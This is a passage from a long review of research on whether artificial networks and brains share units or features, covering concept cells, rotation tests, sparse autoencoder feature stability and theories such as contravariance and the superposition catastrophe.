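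For all language voxels, the original axes are about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one. They fall further short of the best rotation when the target is another language model or a linguistic feature. Because a rotation can turn any direction into an axis, this gap means that much of what the systems share lies along directions that don't correspond to any single unit. De Varda and colleagues call the axes partially canonical, meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor the natural coordinates. They report that Khosla and colleagues found the original axes to be much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and sensory cortex.

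The researchers then compared the models with features that people can name, instead of with the brain. These included whether a sentence is grammatical, whether it is correct to call caterpillars insects, and how pleasant a word is. Rotation lowered the average match for all five groups of features, by between 0.018 and 0.054, though up to three of the 12 models went against the trend in some groups. A single rotation fitted all 16 feature tasks about as well as a separate rotation for each. The models therefore contain a much better set of axes for these features than their units provide.

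Most of the gap between original and rotated axes develops during training. In Pythia models of five sizes, it grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 by the end, with most of the growth coming late.

These results are weaker evidence for shared concept units than the phrase "shared axes" might suggest. A unit passes the test if it matches better than a random direction, even if it responds to dozens of unrelated things. The researchers also counted negative correlations as matches, so a unit active for everything except Jennifer Aniston would perfectly match a unit active only for her. When they required positive correlations, the brain result for the 243 sentences became marginal, which they attribute to the largest GPT-2.

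### Can the brain predict the model?

Comparisons between networks and brains usually test whether a model's units can predict the activity of neurons. This test can make a model look more brain-like than it is. If a model has 1,000 units and 100 of them are enough to predict every recorded neuron, the model will get a perfect score regardless of how the other 900 respond.

Sabine Muzellec, Kohitij Kar and their colleagues at York University in Canada therefore also ran the test in reverse, measuring how well neurons in the macaque inferotemporal cortex predicted the units of vision models. *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (York University, 2026) describes how they recorded these neurons and used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces and chairs, along with 300 drawings, outlines and other artistic versions.

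The study's preprint, *Reverse Predictivity*, reports that models that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons couldn't predict. Neurons from different monkeys predicted each other equally well, so the asymmetry between models and neurons is less likely to come from the method. But the electrodes record only a small sample of the neurons in the area, so a unit that these neurons can't predict may still have a counterpart elsewhere in the brain.

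The units that the neurons predict best also seem to matter more for behaviour. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, the best-predicted tenth of a model's units was better than the worst-predicted tenth at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart.

Comparing one animal with another also gives a realistic standard for a good match, since no model should have to resemble a monkey's brain more closely than another monkey's brain does. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) builds on this idea by comparing models with brains using the kind of mapping that relates one animal's responses to another's. Its results favour topographic networks, whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex.

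### A handful of shared dimensions

The York results suggest that only part of a network resembles the brain. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) estimated how large that part is. They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then measured how well they could predict each of more than 200,000 components from other networks, which they called the component's universality, and from fMRI activity in the visual cortex. The scans covered 872 images, each seen by eight people.

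Most components were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. A small minority were highly similar to both other networks and the brain. This pattern held across 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights, 19 architectures, and nine networks trained on different tasks. Almost no component was similar to the brain but missing from other networks, which suggests that architecture and task have little influence on what networks share with the visual cortex.

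The universal components of trained networks were much more similar to the brain than the components shared by networks with random weights. Random networks share some components because photographs have regular statistics that survive random processing. The universal components of trained networks also captured more than simple visual properties, since they grouped images into animals, food and sports, for example. Universal components therefore aren't simply the easiest ones to predict.

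Chen and Bonner report that reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its measured similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* also supports a link between universality and the brain. Among 162 vision models, those with more universal dimensions better predicted recordings from the macaque inferotemporal cortex, with a correlation of 0.74.

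Ten dimensions can separate animals from food, but a network needs far more to distinguish thousands of individuals. The result therefore shows that the usual similarity scores reflect only a small part of a network. At the 0.54% sparsity that Waydo and colleagues estimated for the MTL, a typical concept cell would respond to about five of the 872 images. Adding or removing such a unit would barely change a score dominated by a few broad dimensions.

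Chen and Bonner found the same pattern when they paired principal components one to one. Principal components are also directions rather than individual units, so this result is evidence that the networks share directions, but not that their units match.

### From visual cortex to concept cells

The comparisons with brains have used fMRI voxels or macaque visual neurons. Neither can substitute for human concept cells, because a voxel pools the activity of many neurons and macaque inferotemporal neurons belong to an earlier, visual stage of processing.

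Even for macaque neurons, the evidence that individual network units match them is mixed. Arend, Han and colleagues reported many one-to-one matches between a network's units and neurons in *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons* (2018), but described their results as preliminary. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared how neurons and network units respond to objects turned to different angles. A macaque neuron typically responds most strongly around one preferred angle, whereas most of the network units had several peaks. Two systems can represent the same objects as similar even when their units respond quite differently to rotation.

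*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* compared a face-recognition network with 53 recording channels in the inferotemporal cortex of a monkey that was shown 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Some channels corresponded to the network's feature space. The monkey presumably had no idea who the celebrities were, so the match probably reflects how the faces look, and using celebrities doesn't bring the comparison any closer to concept cells.

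Human recordings suggest that the brain's resemblance to artificial networks may weaken from the visual areas to the MTL. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, 41% to 44% of the visually responsive channels in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, followed an axis in a network's feature space. One such axis ran from natural to artificial objects. Cao and colleagues found no more such neurons in the MTL than expected by chance. The recordings and criteria differ, however, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Both studies related each channel or neuron to many network features at once, rather than to a single unit.

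None of these studies matched individual network units to individual concept cells. Goh and colleagues came closest when they likened CLIP's Spider-Man unit to the Halle Berry cell, but they had no data on how the two responded to the same set of pictures.

A direct test would show CLIP the pictures and written names that a patient had seen, and look for the unit that best matches each concept cell. It would need several pictures of each person, because if a cell responds to only one of 100 pictures, about 25 of the 2,500 units in the CLIP layer that Goh and colleagues studied would respond most strongly to that picture by chance. Researchers could choose the best unit using some photographs of Halle Berry, then test it on other photographs of her, her name and pictures of other people. They could also rotate CLIP's activation space to check whether the unit matches the cell better than an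 arbitrary direction does. The test would work only for people and things that the patient knows and CLIP can recognize, which rules out the patient's family and the hospital staff.

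## Whether separately trained networks share features found by sparse autoencoders

A search for matching units can fail even when two networks have learned the same features, because in superposition each network may mix its features across units differently. Researchers therefore compare directions in activation space instead of units, and usually find them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### The same features in different mixtures

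Suppose each unit in one network carries a single feature, while each unit in another carries an equal mixture of three. If the features vary independently, the highest correlation between a unit in the first network and a unit in the second is 1/√3, or about 0.58. With *n* features per mixed unit, it is 1/√*n*. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, give this example and another in which both networks mix features in pairs. If one network combines feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other combines 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, the best-matching units share only one feature and have a correlation of 0.5.

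Training does produce such differences, at least in small networks. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units, starting the two networks in each pair from different random weights. For the features that both networks represented, almost every unit's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. When the researchers compared SAE entries instead of units, the match improved sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units but got worse for those with 8, probably because the 8-unit networks shared few features.

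The results for real image classifiers were mixed. Comparing SAE entries improved the match in a deep layer of two ResNets and in both tested layers of two vision transformers, but worsened it in the ResNets' middle layer. SAE entries also predicted fMRI activity in the visual cortex better than the original units did, by 13.9% for a ResNet and 3.5% for a transformer in one representative participant. Nobody knows the true features of a real classifier, so Longon and colleagues can't rule out that the SAEs created new features instead of undoing the mixing.

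Superposition can also hide a likeness from measures of shared geometry, even though these ignore rotations. Take two networks that each store four features in two units:

| Feature | Network one | Network two |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bridge | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Pump | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

If only one feature is active at a time, projecting onto the four directions and applying ReLU recovers it perfectly in either network. But no rotation turns one network into the other, because the grandmother and bridge features are 2 apart in network one and 1.4 apart in network two.

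Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated how large this effect can be. If two networks compress the same *n* features into *m* units in unrelated random ways, and *m* is much smaller than *n*, their expected similarity is roughly *m*/*n* on two standard measures of geometry, including CKA. With 1,000 features in 100 units, networks that share every feature would score about 0.1. In simulations, such pairs could score lower than pairs that shared only some of their features but compressed them less.

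Unrelated random mixtures are a worst case, and networks trained on similar data may mix their features in similar ways. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tuning in the visual system is strikingly similar across individuals, and cite the 2005 concept cell recordings as one example. Those recordings are a poor example because the patients' cells represented concepts in the same format but did not respond to the same set of celebrities.

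The researchers also tested pairs of pretrained image models from the DINO and CLIP families. One model's SAE entries usually predicted the other's activations better than its raw activations did. However, they trained the SAEs of each pair jointly, with an objective that rewarded rebuilding each model's activations from the other's sparse code. Some of the improvement may come from that training.

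### Three ways to match features

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model are the easiest to compare. The directions in their dictionaries, called decoder directions, lie in the same space, so researchers can calculate the cosine similarity between any two. Many count two features as the same if the similarity is at least 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Two random directions are unlikely to be this similar, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular.

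Researchers can compare features across two models by running the same text through both and looking for features that are active on the same tokens. They compare activity because directions in different models have no common axes and often differ in their number of dimensions. The comparison is simplest when both models split text into tokens the same way, which limits the choice of models.

The third method trains one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several models at once. Each entry has a separate decoder direction for each model, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains that the relative lengths of these directions indicate whether a feature is shared. When two models are compared, directions of about equal length mean that the feature helps rebuild both models' activations. If the length of one direction is close to zero, the feature belongs to the other model.

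*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applied this method to an ordinary language model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It found 18,940 shared features and only 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. But it warns that the standard training objective overestimates shared structure when the two models' activations differ substantially. Because the dictionary is limited, training favours entries that help with both models over entries that help with only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this by setting aside a tenth of the dictionary for shared features and leaving the rest freer to specialize.

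### Feature spaces across language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared eight pairs of related models, such as two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Gemma 2. They matched each feature in one model to the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. They discarded feature pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation or padding, pairs whose five top tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. Typically about 20% of the feature pairs remained.

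The researchers then tested whether the remaining features were arranged similarly in both models. Their main measure, SVCCA, finds weighted sums of the coordinates in each space that correlate as strongly as possible across the paired features. A high score means that a linear map relates the main directions of the two spaces. For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. Middle layers generally matched best, and the very first layers didn't match at all.

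The matching features have related arrangements, but the result doesn't show that most features match. Lan and colleagues say they don't expect whole feature spaces to be alike. They also correlated the Gemma features over only 22,500 tokens, in which a feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about twice. This sample therefore provides very little evidence about rare features, which would include a feature for one particular person.

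### Two dictionaries from one model

The roughly 80% of pairs that Lan and colleagues discarded may not show how much the models differ, because two SAEs can learn different features even from the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

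The researchers paired the 32,768 entries of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions, which determine when an entry becomes active. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard. Taking each feature's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary instead gave almost the same figure.

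When researchers trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many more SAEs they trained. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features.

Many of the unmatched features had accurate descriptions, although features that recurred in more dictionaries were easier to describe on average. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature assigned as its match in the other dictionary responded to single characters or short strings inside longer words, often in other languages.

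Given these figures, two SAEs could match only 30% or 42% of features even if the two models had identical features, so a low match rate between models may be due to the SAEs. The ceiling for such a comparison is the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same model and matched by the same rule, much as agreement between people sets the ceiling for models of fMRI data. Lan's 20% and Paulo and Belrose's 42% come from different rules, so their ratio is not meaningful. Matches between models are also harder to interpret, because the matching features may just be the ones that any SAE finds easily.

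The type of SAE also makes a large difference. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active entries. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with a penalty reported that dictionaries for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features.

### What the unstable features are

An unmatched feature could be absent from the second dictionary, or the second dictionary could divide the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to distinguish these two cases by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature.

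On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Around 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for the unstable features' lower activity.

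Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but they occupied the same region across SAEs. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features also captured those of other SAEs well. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. They also found the plane but divided it differently from run to run, so features in it reappeared only about 25% of the time.

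This explanation is plausible for some of the unstable features in GPT-2, though the researchers don't claim it covers them all. The real region also has far more dimensions than a plane. By their measure, its effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's, which makes an overlap between two such regions less surprising.

As a control, researchers trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. Stability therefore reflects something the model has learned, which high description scores alone can't establish.

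### Crowded features recur more

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that stable features tend to have closer neighbours than unstable ones. They had expected the opposite, because unstable features might come from regions where many directions compete. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and measured crowding as a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. When one stable and one unstable feature were picked at random, the stable feature was more crowded about 82% of the time, but more frequently active only 61% of the time.

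The matches seem to be real, even though a crowded feature might pass the 0.7 threshold just because the other dictionary has many directions nearby. The matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, whereas the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that get many dictionary entries in every run, and that isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights.

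The crowding result is compatible with the finding about reproducible regions, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for many directions that are far apart. But the result is a reason not to take the artificial example too literally, since twenty features in a plane are necessarily crowded, and Lim and colleagues found that crowded features are usually the stable ones.

The share of stable features depended heavily on how many entries were active at a time, which is undesirable in a measuring tool. Lim and colleagues found 64% of the features stable with 64 active entries, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. With 256, most entries were never or hardly ever active, but even among those active often enough to study, only about 16% were stable.

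### More data and larger dictionaries

Longer training makes dictionaries more alike, up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell early in training, then levelled off, and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on little data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For a variant of TopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference SAE. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well even when most of their features differ.

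Weak matches can also be misleading. At 5 million tokens, matching features by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of them, but few of these pairs were closely aligned. In one moderately aligned pair from another type of SAE, one feature responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues may also have overestimated the overlap. In two of their three published examples, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs had started from the same random weights.

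Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features, only a few of which are active for any input. Under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all of them should then learn the most prevalent ones, and larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones. The usual view is instead that a broad feature in a small dictionary disappears in a larger one because it splits into narrower features.

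The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 73% of the directions in a 4,096-entry dictionary for Google's gemini-embedding-2 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, compared with 69% for the other model. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%. In both tests, more prevalent features were more likely to persist.

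The third prediction was that broad features lost in medium-sized dictionaries would return in larger ones. As predicted, the feature for text beginning with "a" got worse and then better as the dictionary grew. But the dip disappeared when the researchers allowed more active entries in the smaller dictionaries, so too strict a limit may have caused the splitting.

The theory passed tests it could have failed, which most claims about true features have not done. This doesn't establish that atomic features exist, because common patterns in the data might also produce features that persist. The persistent features are also a small group, since the roughly 3,000 that survived from the 4,096-entry dictionary would fill only about 2% of the largest dictionary.

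The figures from these studies fit together better than they first appear to:

| Study | Model | Dictionary entries | Test | Features that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 4,096 | Match in all five larger SAEs | 73% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Match in both other SAEs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Match in at least 95% of 95 other SAEs | 52% |
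| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Match in one other SAE | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Match in one other SAE | 30% |

Larger dictionaries have lower rates, as we would expect if all SAEs find the common features but fill their remaining entries differently. The models and tests differ too much for the table to prove this, but Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend when they varied only dictionary size.

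### Where would Jennifer Aniston fall?

Frequent features recur more often than rare ones on average. In GPT-2, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. But frequency poorly predicts whether a particular feature will recur. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features were the least likely to recur, yet many unmatched features were more active than features found in all nine SAEs. When Lim and colleagues repeated their analysis on GPT-2, frequency predicted stability no better than chance.

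The kind of feature seems to matter more. According to the automatic descriptions in the GPT-2 study, unstable features mostly responded to spelling, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features. Stable features included single words and broad concepts that can be expressed in many ways. Stable and unstable features therefore differed more in whether they responded to meaning or spelling than in how abstract they were. This is a mildly encouraging sign that separately trained networks might share features that represent people.

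None of these studies measured how often features for particular people or places recur. Lan and colleagues came closest, by comparing groups of matched features across models:

| Group | Models | Matched features | SVCCA score | Score with random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Pythia-70M and 160M | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Countries | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | Pythia-70M and 160M | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
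| People and roles | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The result for countries in Gemma wasn't statistically significant. More importantly, the scores measure how features are arranged after matching, not how many had no match. The researchers chose the groups by keywords, and a feature for a role doesn't represent a particular individual.

Peng and colleagues found a feature for one person, the saxophonist John Coltrane, beneath features for jazz and for music. It comes from their largest dictionary for gemini-embedding-2, so they couldn't check whether it persists in a larger one. Smaller dictionaries may have no room for such features. A feature for Jennifer Aniston would be more likely to be shared between networks because of its meaning but less likely because of its rarity, and the existing figures don't show which would matter more.

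## Why brains and networks might converge, and why they might not

Concept cells are good evidence for universal features in AI only if the same pressure produced selective units in both brains and CLIP, since that pressure should then act on other networks too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists common representations across models among the phenomena that still need explaining. Several causes are possible, and they would explain different kinds of similarity.

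### Harder tasks have fewer solutions

Brains and networks might converge because the tasks they solve are hard. In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued that, for networks of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two networks that solve it are more likely to be alike. They called this the contravariance principle. For example, a network can tell a black image from a white one using any single pixel, but far fewer strategies will sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

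Yamins and Nayebi turned a version of this idea into theorems in *Contravariance Theory* (2026). Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant, converts one network's activation vectors into the other's. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one network equals a unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. Both definitions use the values before ReLU.

Weak alignment alone doesn't imply strong alignment. In the two-unit example from the start, the rotated network has the same geometry as the original but no matching units. After ReLU, however, the geometries differ. In the original network, a bridge alone produces (0, 1), while a bridge and grandmother at half strength each produce (0.5, 0.5). The rotated network represents the same two inputs as (−0.7, 0.7) and (0, 0.7). ReLU leaves the original vectors as they are but turns both rotated ones into (0,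 0.7). The next layer of the rotated network therefore receives the same activations for both inputs, and no linear map can convert these into the original network's two different vectors.

Networks that match linearly both before and after ReLU must therefore apply it along the same axes, at least along the axes they use. An axis is used if some inputs put the unit above zero and others below, and if the next layer gives weight to the unit's output. Let *d* be the number of units in the layer, and let *m* be the smallest number of used axes with which any network of that design can solve the task. If two networks that solve the task are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, then

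share of units with an exact match ≥ *m*/*d*

If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 300 of them, at least 30% of the units in one network have an exact counterpart in the other. The theorem guarantees nothing about the remaining 700. If the first network happens to use 600 axes, all 600 have counterparts, but we would have to inspect the network to know that. If the task required only 20 axes, the theorem would guarantee counterparts for 2% of the units.

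A second set of theorems addresses why networks would be weakly aligned in the first place. If two networks match linearly at their last layer and are minimal, meaning roughly that no unit in a layer duplicates what others do, the match generally extends back through the earlier layers one by one. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. It can fail only for exceptional weights that a random draw would almost never produce. Training doesn't draw weights at random, so it could favour these exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should, but they leave the question open.

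Real networks match only approximately, and the error can grow with each layer further back. If it doubled each time, it would be 32 times as large after five layers. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the growth factors for real networks, so the theorems don't yet predict how many units any particular pair should share.

### Do large models or the hippocampus meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi suspect that large models use a good share of their units. Language models keep getting better at predicting text as they get bigger, which suggests that they use the extra width. Even a unit that is active on only one token in 100,000 can be in use, so sparse activity doesn't show that units are wasted. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that a proper estimate of the share would require experiments such as removing units or retraining narrower networks.

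The existing evidence on matching units makes it seem unlikely that large models come close to meeting all the conditions. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights and found that just 1% to 5% of the feed-forward units were universal. The theorems should apply best to feed-forward layers. (GPT-2 uses a smooth relative of ReLU, and Yamins and Nayebi expect their results to extend to it.) A strict criterion for universality may have excluded some weaker matches. If that doesn't explain the low percentage, either the networks were far from weakly aligned or the task required few of their units. Chen and Bonner found that most components of a vision network are specific to that network, which is also evidence against weak alignment of whole layers.

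In a transformer, the theorems guarantee matching axes inside the feed-forward and attention parts but not in the residual stream. This may help explain why de Varda and colleagues, who examined the residual stream, found only a small effect of rotation, but it doesn't explain why they found any effect.

Something other than ReLU can apparently make the axes that correspond to individual units differ from other directions. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) measured how well a small subset of a model's units could predict one person's brain scans, compared with equally small subsets after a random rotation. In several vision transformers, the original units predicted the scans much better, even though no activation function acts on those layers' outputs. One explanation they mention is the optimizer,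 the procedure that updates the weights. Common optimizers keep separate running statistics for each weight, so they treat the units' axes differently from other directions.

There is some direct evidence that task demands matter. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study of recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar across training runs, although the weights became more different. Srivastava and colleagues trained 180 small image classifiers while pushing one layer towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. However, their alignment score also reflects the geometry of the whole layer, so the networks pushed away from the reference may have done worse because they lost useful geometry rather than useful axes.

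The theorems fit the hippocampus much less well. They compare two solutions to the same task, but CLIP matches images with captions, while the medial temporal lobe (MTL) helps form memories. Nobody has measured whether two people's hippocampi are weakly aligned, let alone a hippocampus and a network. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. But removing the identity-selective neurons from the marmoset recordings barely affected decoding, which suggests considerable redundancy.

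Even where the theorems apply, they concern whether units match across networks, not whether each unit is selective for one concept. Two networks in which every unit responds to the same mixture of cats and cars would still be perfectly strongly aligned. Contravariance could therefore explain why networks share axes without explaining why concept cells exist.

### When learning gives each neuron one variable

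In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask why a unit should represent just one thing. They assume that the world has latent variables, which are hidden quantities such as how strongly a bridge or a dog is present in a scene, and that these combine in a complicated but reversible way to produce the network's input. Their theorems describe the units of a network that learns to label these inputs, assuming training succeeds perfectly.

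The result depends on the number of units, *m*, and the number of independent combinations of the latent variables that affect the labels, *n*′. If *m* is at least *n*′, the part of the network's activity that affects its answers is a weighted sum of the latent variables. This is a strong result because the network could in principle have learned any distorted version of them. But each unit may still mix many variables. If *m* is smaller than *n*′, the best network generally distorts the variables, and a linear map can't recover them.

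Under additional conditions, each unit carries a single variable. The network must have exactly as many units as there are variables, neither the variables nor the activity may be negative, and training must favour the least active of equally accurate networks. Training then disfavours mixing variables in a unit, because mixing increases activity. Suppose there are two independent variables, each with a mean and a variance of 1. A unit that carries only the first has a mean squared activity of 2, the variance plus the square of the mean. A unit that carries 0.7 of each has about the same variance but a mean of 1.4, so its mean squared activity is about 3. Subtracting one variable from the other would lower the mean, but the unit's activity would then sometimes be negative.

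In simulations that met these conditions, each unit gradually came to respond to a single variable. Units kept responding to mixtures of variables when Zhou and Klindt allowed negative activity or used latent variables without the sparse, non-negative distribution.

The other route to single variables leaves each unit responding to a mix of them. Suppose there are 1,000 latent variables, only a few of which are present at a time, and the labels depend on 200 combinations of them. A network with 200 units can't give every variable its own unit, but it can learn the 200 combinations. A sparse method can then identify the few variables that produced a given activation vector, provided that no two sparse sets of variables produce the same vector. The three colours stored in two units meet this condition if only one colour is present at a time, but not if all three can be, because all three at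 full strength give the same vector as none. With 150 units, the network would be too small to learn all the combinations, and recovery would no longer be guaranteed.

Zhou and Klindt suggest that this explains why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work. In their simulations, a supervised sparse method recovered the variables almost perfectly. An unsupervised method, which is closer to an SAE, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one variable was active at a time, and did worse when more were active.

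The MTL looks more like the first case. Neurons can't fire at negative rates, spikes use energy, and concept cells are nearly silent most of the time. But a typical picture activates millions of MTL neurons, whereas the theorem allows one neuron per variable. The theorem also assumes that the network learns to classify, which is probably not what the MTL is for. And the recordings suggest that a typical cell responds to dozens of concepts, which is hard to reconcile with one variable per neuron unless the variables are much broader than concepts.

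A language model looks more like the second case. Predicting the next token is a form of classification, and the model probably represents more features than it has units. But it may have too few units for the guarantee to hold. The choice among 50,000 tokens could depend on almost 50,000 combinations of latent variables, while the smallest GPT-2 has only 768 units in its residual stream. If the true number of combinations exceeds the number of units, the theory predicts distortion, and an SAE could recover only an approximation.

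The theory also implies that units standing for one variable should recur in other systems. Zhou and Klindt tested this by giving each unit an automatic interpretability score and finding its best match in another system. More interpretable units had better matches in all 12 comparisons among four vision models, and the pattern was weaker in three small language models. Between two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant. The model results fit the theory, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that a unit that responds to something common and distinctive is easier both to interpret and to match.

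The biggest assumption is that the world has a true set of sparse latent variables. Zhou and Klindt say that whether it does may be a philosophical question that no amount of data will settle.

### Holding several things in mind at once

People can hold several things in short-term memory at once, which may favour selective neurons. Suppose four units represent four names: Rachel as (1, 1, 0, 0), Monica as (0, 0, 1, 1), Joey as (1, 0, 1, 0) and Ross as (0, 1, 0, 1). Each name has a distinct pattern, but Rachel and Monica together give (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do Joey and Ross. Psychologists call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe. If each name has its own unit, as in an example from the University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), every combination stays distinct.

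Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) tested the argument in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, using the recurrent networks mentioned earlier. These networks developed units for single letters and words only when they had to hold several words at once, and the more words a network had to hold, the more of these units it developed.

In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) found that a network developed selective units when it learned to handle new words, even though distributed codes are supposed to help networks generalize. They built 1,000 three-letter words and trained a network with 200 hidden units to recall lists of up to nine words. After training on only 30 words, the network recalled familiar words but failed badly on new ones, and its units showed no clear preferences. After training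 on 300 words, it recalled new words very well, and it had units selective for 23 of the 30 letters by a loose criterion, or 14 by a stricter one. Switching off one selective unit made the network fail on about 25% of the words containing that unit's letter, and on almost none of the others.

Bowers and colleagues suggest that with 30 words, the network could resolve an ambiguous blend by guessing the most likely familiar words. With 300 words, they think, too many combinations fitted each blend, so the network had to represent each letter separately.

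This is the best experimental evidence that a particular demand can cause selectivity, because the researchers changed the demand and kept the network's design the same. But a sparse code, in which different items share few units, also keeps most combinations distinct, so avoiding ambiguity doesn't require a separate unit for each item. Also, the argument is about the cortex, and Bowers and colleagues give a different reason for selective cells in the hippocampus.

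This applies only partly to current models. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it can hold "Rachel" and "Monica" in different places without adding their patterns together. The problem returns when one vector has to summarize several things, as CLIP's final vector does for an image with several objects.

### What it costs to store a memory

The usual efficiency argument against grandmother cells is that a distributed code can represent far more things with the same number of neurons. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, accept this for representing what a person currently sees, which could be any of countless faces, but argue that it fails for stored memories.

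Collins and Jin base their argument on the capacity of synapses, the connections between neurons where the brain stores what it has learned. They estimate that a synapse can usefully store about one bit and that a neuron has about 10,000 synapses. They also estimate that remembering a person, including their face, their name and everything else one knows about them, takes about 10,000 bits. Five thousand such memories would then need 50 million synapses, or 5,000 neurons, however the brain encodes them, so giving each memory its own neuron requires no more neurons than any other scheme.

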